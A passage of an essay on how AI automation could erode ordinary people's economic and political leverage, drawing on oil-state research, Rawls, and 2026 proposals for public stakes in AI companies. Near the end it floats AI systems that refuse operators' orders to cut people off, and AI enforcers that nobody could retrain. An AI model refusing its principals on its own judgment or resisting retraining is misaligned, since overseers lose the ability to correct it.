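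Automation could make revolt more tempting. In the example, poor people who get no concessions gain from a revolution only if more than a fifth of the economy survives the fighting. If machines raised total income a hundredfold, to 40,000, while each poor person still got 1, they would gain if more than 0.2 percent survived. The rich would therefore have more to fear, unless they could make revolt almost hopeless.

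AI might make it easier for governments to suppress revolts. Drago and Laine expect surveillance to reveal nearly every major threat to a government, and cheap autonomous drones to defeat armed uprisings. They also describe an ancient precedent for weapons changing who holds power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. If drones make a few owners stronger than any crowd, they would concentrate power and wealth again.

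Automating police and soldiers may therefore matter more than automating offices and farms. A government that got all its money from machines would still have to worry about a revolt if it depended on human soldiers, who have parents and neighbors among the protesters.

The model also assumes that the rich can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by saying that people are hard to exclude once they can vote and have formed parties. Without that assumption, giving people the vote would be hardly more convincing than promising them money. The assumption failed in France, where the Second Republic gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year. Taking the vote back would become easier if machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might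 resist.

### Rulers who live on oil

No country has automated all its work, but some governments already rely on income that takes few workers to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states. If people's power depends on rulers needing their taxes, these states should be less democratic than others.

Oil states are usually authoritarian. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those exporting more oil were more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but other commodity exports did not. *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* (Stanford's Europe Center, 2026) summarizes a talk in which the political scientist Lucan Way reported that about 90 percent of oil states were authoritarian between 2000 and 2021, compared with roughly 70 percent of poor countries.

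But an oil-rich country may be authoritarian for other reasons. Its rulers may have been autocrats before anyone found oil, or its history may have made democracy unlikely anyway. To address this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with themselves over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no resource curse. In their main analysis of oil, which covered 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. Among 53 countries that relied heavily on natural resources, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in 8, tended to rise in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26.

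In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross analyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. According to one estimate they cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

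From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at nearly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person each year. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500, the rate was five times as high.

They also explain why Haber and Menaldo's comparison of each country with its own past was misleading. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much more, so oil may still have held them back.

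The timing fits the argument about leverage well, because oil began to protect autocrats when they started to receive the money. But the estimated effect is modest and depends on the year it is assumed to begin. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross calculate that after 1984, oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in the scores of oil-producing countries.

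Other researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses differences in geology, which governments can't choose, and finds that producing oil does make a country less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent use several statistical methods and three measures of democracy and freedom, and find no robust long-run effect.

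Scholars agree more on a narrower claim, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross (2015) concluded this after reviewing the research. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see substantial evidence for it, though scholars still disagree about whether a general resource curse exists.

We should be careful in applying these results to AI. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, and their oil may run out, so their rulers have some reason to develop other industries. AI could replace those soldiers and clerks, and it wouldn't run out. The evidence from oil states may therefore understate how much leverage people would lose under full automation. But that evidence is strongest for governments that were already authoritarian, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen in a democracy.

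### What people get when rulers don't need them

Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had just over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

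Eibl and Hertog think the fear of revolt explains much of the difference. Rulers who face a credible threat build welfare states to keep the peace, as Oman's did. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this where the threat is frequent enough. Omanis got hospitals and schools, but the sultan kept control. Their case shows that people can get a decent income from a ruler who doesn't need their labor, as long as he fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last under advanced AI, because a ruler who became safe from revolt could go back to repression.

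Way offers a different explanation of how oil weakens people politically, one that applies even when the ruler is generous. Citizens who rely on the government for jobs or benefits risk losing them if they join the opposition, and business owners who need licenses and contracts face a similar risk. As a result, the opposition has few members and little money. Way acknowledges that the causation also runs in reverse, since autocrats often take over industries to make people dependent.

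This supports Kulveit and colleagues' warning about basic income and Adler's view that people aren't free if their living depends on an official's will. A payment that courts protect would be safer, but someone would still have to enforce the courts' decisions.

### Productive people can lose leverage too

Workers can lose leverage even while their labor is still needed. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue that American workers lost bargaining power over several decades as unions shrank and shareholders pressed managers to cut labor costs. Comparing individual workers, industries and states, they find that weaker worker power goes with lower wages and higher profits. They think this loss of power explains labor's falling share of income better than companies' growing power over their customers does, because it also explains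 why unemployment could fall so low without setting off inflation.

In this account, employers needed workers about as much as before, but workers found it harder to act together. Likewise, in the example of labor and the machine owner, a hundred separate workers could get much less than a single union even before automation. A fall in the labor share therefore doesn't by itself show that machines have made people less necessary, because it can also reflect weaker organization among workers.

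Wages can also rise while the labor share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) models an economy with competitive markets and estimates that a technological change that lowered the labor share would raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries it covers. But it warns that if workers own little capital, the result could threaten the stability of democratic governments. People might earn more each year while economic power shifts to the owners of machines. The model wouldn't apply where the labor share fell because employers had gained bargaining power, as Stansbury and Summers believe happened in the United States.

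AI could also take leverage away from people who have so far kept it. Many earlier machines took over routine tasks and left professionals hard to replace. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that AI exposes both routine and non-routine cognitive work to automation. Lawyers, managers and engineers might then lose leverage as factory workers did, though they would probably start with more savings and better political connections.

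### Power without production

A group can keep its political power after employers stop needing its labor. Retired people are the most familiar example. They produce little for the market, but politicians hesitate to cut their pensions because retirees vote.

Retired people are still in a different position from people after full automation. Workers pay for pensions, expect to receive them one day, and often have parents who already do. A government that stopped respecting retired people's votes would therefore anger workers as well, and it needs the workers. If nobody worked, retired people would lose these allies. Their case shows that a minority can have power without producing anything in a society that still needs everyone else, but not that a whole population could.

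The example can also be read more hopefully. Once everyone can vote, politicians compete for votes regardless of what each voter produces, and a politician who proposes ending elections will probably lose the next one. Democracy therefore has some ability to sustain itself that doesn't depend on labor. This works as long as the people who run the courts, the army and the civil service accept the results, which is why replacing them with machines under one person's command would be so dangerous.

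Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its national investment fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and Norwegians have benefited directly from it. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a working legal system.

Other evidence suggests that Norway isn't a lucky exception. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted combinations of similar countries that didn't. Most became less democratic than their comparison groups in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross cite studies showing that oil helps autocracies survive but has no effect on democracies on average. Even a less wealthy democracy may cope. In *Ballots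 over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that a huge oil discovery has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, although its effects may take longer to appear.

Norway is good evidence that strong institutions built when labor was essential can survive a sudden change in who funds the government and control a great source of wealth. But the Norwegian government has always needed its people. Oil provides only about 30 percent of its revenue, and Norwegians still do the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army. Norway therefore doesn't show whether such institutions would last if labor were no longer needed.

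## Can a fair share be secured before leverage is lost?

Norway had working courts and a stable democracy before it had oil. People who want a fair share of AI may likewise need to settle the terms while owners and governments still depend on them. Once that dependence ends, they could still have a good moral claim but be unable to enforce it.

### Why contribution and leverage fall together

The leverage a worker gets from threatening to quit roughly matches her marginal contribution, because her employer would lose only what he couldn't replace. A machine that can do her job lowers both her marginal contribution and her leverage.

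With two parties, the match is exact. Suppose labor can make a alone, the owner can make b alone, and together they make T. Labor's Shapley value is then

(a + T − b)/2

Suppose the two sides bargain instead of dividing the total by desert. Each keeps what it could make alone, and they split the gain from agreeing evenly. Labor gets a + (T − a − b)/2, the same amount it would get by desert, which is 60 before automation and 25 afterwards. Real bargainers may split the gain unevenly, but automation leaves only 10 to split.

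In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. A party has a threat advantage if it can get better terms because a breakdown in the talks would hurt the other side more. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls also rejects political power, wealth and native endowments as a basis for justice, and says a fair agreement has to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history.

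A defender of contribution could reply that adding something is different from threatening to destroy it, and in one kind of case this is right. Suppose the workers could wreck machines that make 300 of the owner's 1,000. If she believed they would do so without a deal, she would bargain as though she could make only 700 alone, and labor would get 175. The workers contribute nothing by leaving the machines intact, so the contribution principle still gives them 25.

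The reply doesn't answer Rawls's broader point. The hundred workers work just as hard after automation as before, but they lose more than half their income because the owner has acquired a substitute for them. If she also buys the land they could have farmed, they lose another 10. Both losses come from what she owns. A defender could say that help is worth less to someone who already has other help, as a second bridge is worth less beside the first. That is a good reason not to build the second bridge, but it doesn't show that the owner of the first deserves what everyone else has lost.

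People's past work can contribute to AI without giving them much leverage. Writers, for example, can't remove their books from a trained model, so they have little leverage over its developer, but they still have a claim if past contributions count.

Rawls started from an equal division and allowed inequality only where it makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. Higher pay can meet this condition when it gets skilled people to do work that benefits everyone. If machines run without their owner's effort, she needs no extra pay to keep them running. The main remaining reason to let her have more is to give people an incentive to build new machines.

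### Holding the owner to a deal

The owner would do better without an equal or need-based division, and the same is true of even a modest deal. Suppose the parties agree that labor will get 50. Before automation, the owner keeps the other 50 and would have nothing without labor, so she has good reason to keep the deal. After automation, she keeps 980 under the deal but could make 1,000 alone.

Suppose an owner who breaks the deal risks losing everything, perhaps because a court or a crowd takes the machines. The table shows how large that risk has to be before she does better, on average, by keeping the deal. In the last row, the owner and each of the hundred workers get equal amounts.

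| Labor's total | Owner keeps | Owner's gain from leaving | Risk that would deter her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,005 | None | None needed |
| 50 | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| 515 | 515 | 485 | 48.5% |
| 1,020 | 10 | 990 | 99% |

With 100 times the machines, the owner would still gain only 20 by leaving a deal that gives labor a fixed 50, so a risk of 0.02 percent would deter her. The deal would be easy to enforce but hardly worth having, since 50 would be only 0.05 percent of output. If labor had instead agreed on 5 percent of output, the owner would gain nearly 5,000 by leaving, and the risk would have to be about 5 percent to deter her.

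When the parties bargain can matter more than how well they bargain. Suppose nobody has built the machines yet, and the owner can't build them without labor. If the talks fail, labor makes 20 and the owner makes nothing. If they succeed, the two sides together make 1,030 a year. Splitting the gain equally gives labor 525, but the same rule gives it only 25 once the machines exist.

But the owner has to keep her promise after the machines are running, when she would have 505 under the deal and 1,000 without it. European elites also struggled to make believable promises to the poor before they extended the vote. To build AI, a developer needs its own staff, not labor as a whole. Those staff may own shares in the company, and it can often replace the few who object. The public's leverage over developers now lies mostly with governments, which can refuse permits for data centers or delay the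 release of a model.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose preserving ordinary people's leverage by building technologies that keep them economically useful. They distrust any arrangement that leaves people without power and dependent on promises, even if AI makes everyone so rich that sharing costs almost nothing. They argue that neither greed nor rivalry between countries has a natural stopping point, and that a state that treats its people well may lose to a harsher one that fights better.

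That is a good reason to worry about promises, though sharing a small part of a huge output needn't weaken an army much. Their own proposal is also limited. In Restrepo's economy, a worker is never worth more than the compute that could replace her, so tools that made people more useful would delay the loss of leverage, perhaps for a long time, but couldn't make people indispensable again.

### Shares in people's own names

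Property is the most familiar way to give someone an income that doesn't depend on anyone needing her work. Kelso and Adler built their whole plan on it, and some AI developers now propose a version of it.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, matches policies to the severity of job losses in the United States. At about 5 percent unemployment, the company proposes opening existing capital accounts to more people and widening what the accounts can hold, which currently includes index funds but not a stake in AI companies. At 10 percent, it proposes expanding unemployment insurance. It reserves basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing for unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

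Anthropic's order avoids spending money on a problem that may never arrive, but it is a risky way to secure a share, because the unemployed will have little left to bargain with by the time unemployment is unprecedented. Congress could reduce the risk by passing the whole schedule now, with the later stages starting automatically. Unemployment would be a poor trigger by itself, since people can keep their jobs while their pay and leverage shrink. Anthropic also suggests watching wages and labor's share of income.

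Shares held in personal accounts provide income but little control, because fund managers usually vote them. Holders can also give up their stake by selling when they need money. A legislature can tax the shares away, and a company can move its best business into another firm. Still, a government that has to win elections would find it harder to take shares from a hundred million voters than to close one public fund.

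### A public stake

Governments could instead hold the shares for everyone. The most ambitious current proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would have to give half its shares to a public fund. The bill would cover companies that run data centers or make advanced robots, as well as those that train models. Including data centers matters because in Restrepo's model most income eventually goes to whoever owns the compute. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part.

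The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that this could provide more than $1,000 a person. Payments of that size to about 340 million Americans would use up nearly the whole payout, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the fund is also supposed to support.

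The bill offers control as well as income. If each share carries its usual votes, the commission's half would let it block decisions but not make them alone, which is something like Infirm's veto. The two aims could conflict, though. Many fast-growing companies pay no dividends, and if the AI companies paid none, the fund would probably have to sell about 5 percent of its shares each year to raise the cash. The first sale would take its stake below half, so it could no longer block decisions alone, and after ten years the stake would be about 30 percent.

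Congress could repeal the law, and a president with a supportive Senate could look for commissioners who would use the votes for the president's own ends. The courts might also stop the transfer before it began, because the laws that would protect people's shares once they had them also protect the current owners. PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI’s Potential Wealth Boom* describes an August 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, and notes that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer on constitutional grounds.

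The tax could also drive AI companies abroad, as critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect. The bill would still tax a company that moved if people in the United States still managed it or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. That should stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving only on paper, but it wouldn't stop new investors from building the next data center in another country.

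In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Tom's Hardware reports, however, that Trump was exploring ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies, and that Vice President JD Vance said he preferred equity to cash payouts. As of July, the White House had published no detailed plan.

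OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the company discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares and hoped other developers would do the same. The talks were at a very early stage in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't said they would join. If all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent instead of 50, and the fund paid out at the same rate, each American would get about $100 a year.

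In the running example, the machines make 1,000, so a 5 percent share would give labor 50 on top of the 25 it could still earn by working. That would raise labor's income substantially, but 5 percent of the votes would give it almost no influence over decisions.

The stake could reduce public control. At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and a government that owns part of a company loses money when it delays the company's products. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favor. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If the skeptics are right, the offer shows that the public has leverage now, and 5 percent may be a low price for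 it.

OpenAI has also proposed a broader "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the rest of the economy, and quotes OpenAI's warning that the gains could concentrate in a few firms like OpenAI. Spreading the investments would protect people's income if one developer failed, but would give the fund fewer shareholder votes in each developer. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas early and exploratory.

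Supporters of public funds sometimes overstate the developers' commitment to such funds. The summary of Sanders's bill says that Anthropic proposed national funds with stakes in AI, but Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) presents its policy ideas as meriting further study.

The US government has already taken stakes in other industries. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains that the government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel with leftover grant money, so it needed no new funds from Congress. It has also obtained income and control separately. Some companies share revenue with the government in return for permission to export, which gives it no control over them. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government received a "golden share" with special governance rights. A golden share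 in an AI company could let the public block a few listed decisions without owning half the company, but it wouldn't provide people with an income.

### Rights and the machines that enforce them

A constitution could protect people more firmly than an ordinary law, since a simple majority usually can't change it. It could guarantee an income, but current proposals for AI mostly concern power. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes funding long-term income support through taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. It would address control through legal limits, by banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

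He also thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies, so both need checks. He includes his own company, Anthropic, and cites its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one check. These measures would give people some control, mostly by limiting what others can do to them. Most are proposed as ordinary laws, which a later Congress could repeal. Even a constitutional right depends on officials, police officers and soldiers who obey the courts, and machines may replace these people.

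Amodei therefore wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A judge might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to respond to legitimate oversight. The same idea could apply to AI in general. The systems that run power plants, banks and government offices could refuse orders to cut people off from what the law promises them. This would restore some of the leverage that people lose when AI replaces human clerks and soldiers, because an owner who wanted to break the deal would need those systems' help.

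This might work even against a government that ignored its courts, unlike a property title. But anyone able to retrain or replace the systems could quickly undo it. The protection therefore depends on the rules about who may change the systems and on ways to detect unauthorized changes. It would help to split the authority to make changes among several bodies, so that no company or president could act alone.

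Systems built to serve everyone wouldn't provide an income by themselves. A person with an excellent AI adviser but no money or compute could learn what she was entitled to and still be unable to buy food. Giving each person some compute would help, since she could rent it out or decide what to run on it. However, the company that ran the data center could switch it off.

### What an early deal could get wrong

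Acting early has an economic cost. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI could drive the labor share to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that such a tax would hurt workers while their labor still mattered. Investors want a certain after-tax return. If a tax cuts that return, they build fewer machines until it recovers, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less.

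Suppose output is the square root of the product of machines and workers, there are 100 workers, and investors require a 5 percent return after tax. Without a tax, investors build 10,000 units of machines. Output is 1,000, and workers get half, or 500. If the government takes 20 percent of the machines' earnings, investors build only 6,400 units. Output falls to 800 and wages fall to 400. The tax raises 80, so even if workers receive all of it, they end up with 480 instead of 500.

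After full automation, this effect largely disappears. Wages depend on how much compute it takes to replace a worker, and building fewer machines doesn't change that amount. So the tax does least harm to workers after full automation, when they have the least power to get it passed. Albrecht also doubts that the labor share will reach zero. He thinks rapid progress may make machines obsolete so quickly that investors stop adding more while workers still earn perhaps a third or half of all income. If so, a country that had heavily taxed machines in advance would have made its workers poorer to protect them from a fall to zero that didn't happen.

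A government could avoid part of the cost by passing the tax now but starting it only when the labor share falls below a set level. It could also tax existing company shares, since a surprise tax can't discourage investments people have already made. Sanders's bill does this once, but it also takes half of every new company that reaches $200 million in AI sales, and investors will consider that before funding one.

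Terms agreed early can also turn out to be wrong. A deal for a fixed 50 units of output gives labor half of output before automation and about 5 percent after it. A deal for half of the AI companies would be worth little if the profits went to the owners of the land and energy those companies used. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if share prices fell, and the government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares. But households that had come to rely on the payments would still receive less.

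These are good reasons to make a deal easy to revise, but that would also make it easier for a powerful party to get out of it. Having AI systems that nobody could retrain enforce the deal would be the strongest guarantee, but it would also make mistakes the hardest to correct. A reasonable compromise is to protect people's right to vote on the terms more firmly than the terms themselves. Voters could then correct a bad percentage, but an owner or president would find it harder to take away their vote.

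Rawls's objection also applies to labor. If workers get 525 because they could stop the machines from being built, they too have used a threat advantage, and the threat doesn't justify their share even if the result is nearly equal. But people can also use leverage to collect what they are already owed. A lender who threatens to sue is owed the money because of the loan, not the threat. Workers who demand a fair share before automation are in the same position if their claim has some other basis, such as equal citizenship or need.

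The danger is that only people with leverage will secure a fair share. Sanders defends his bill by saying that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, which is a claim about contribution, but the bill's fund would pay only Americans. A writer in Lagos whose work helped train the same models would get nothing from it, and she can't vote in American elections.
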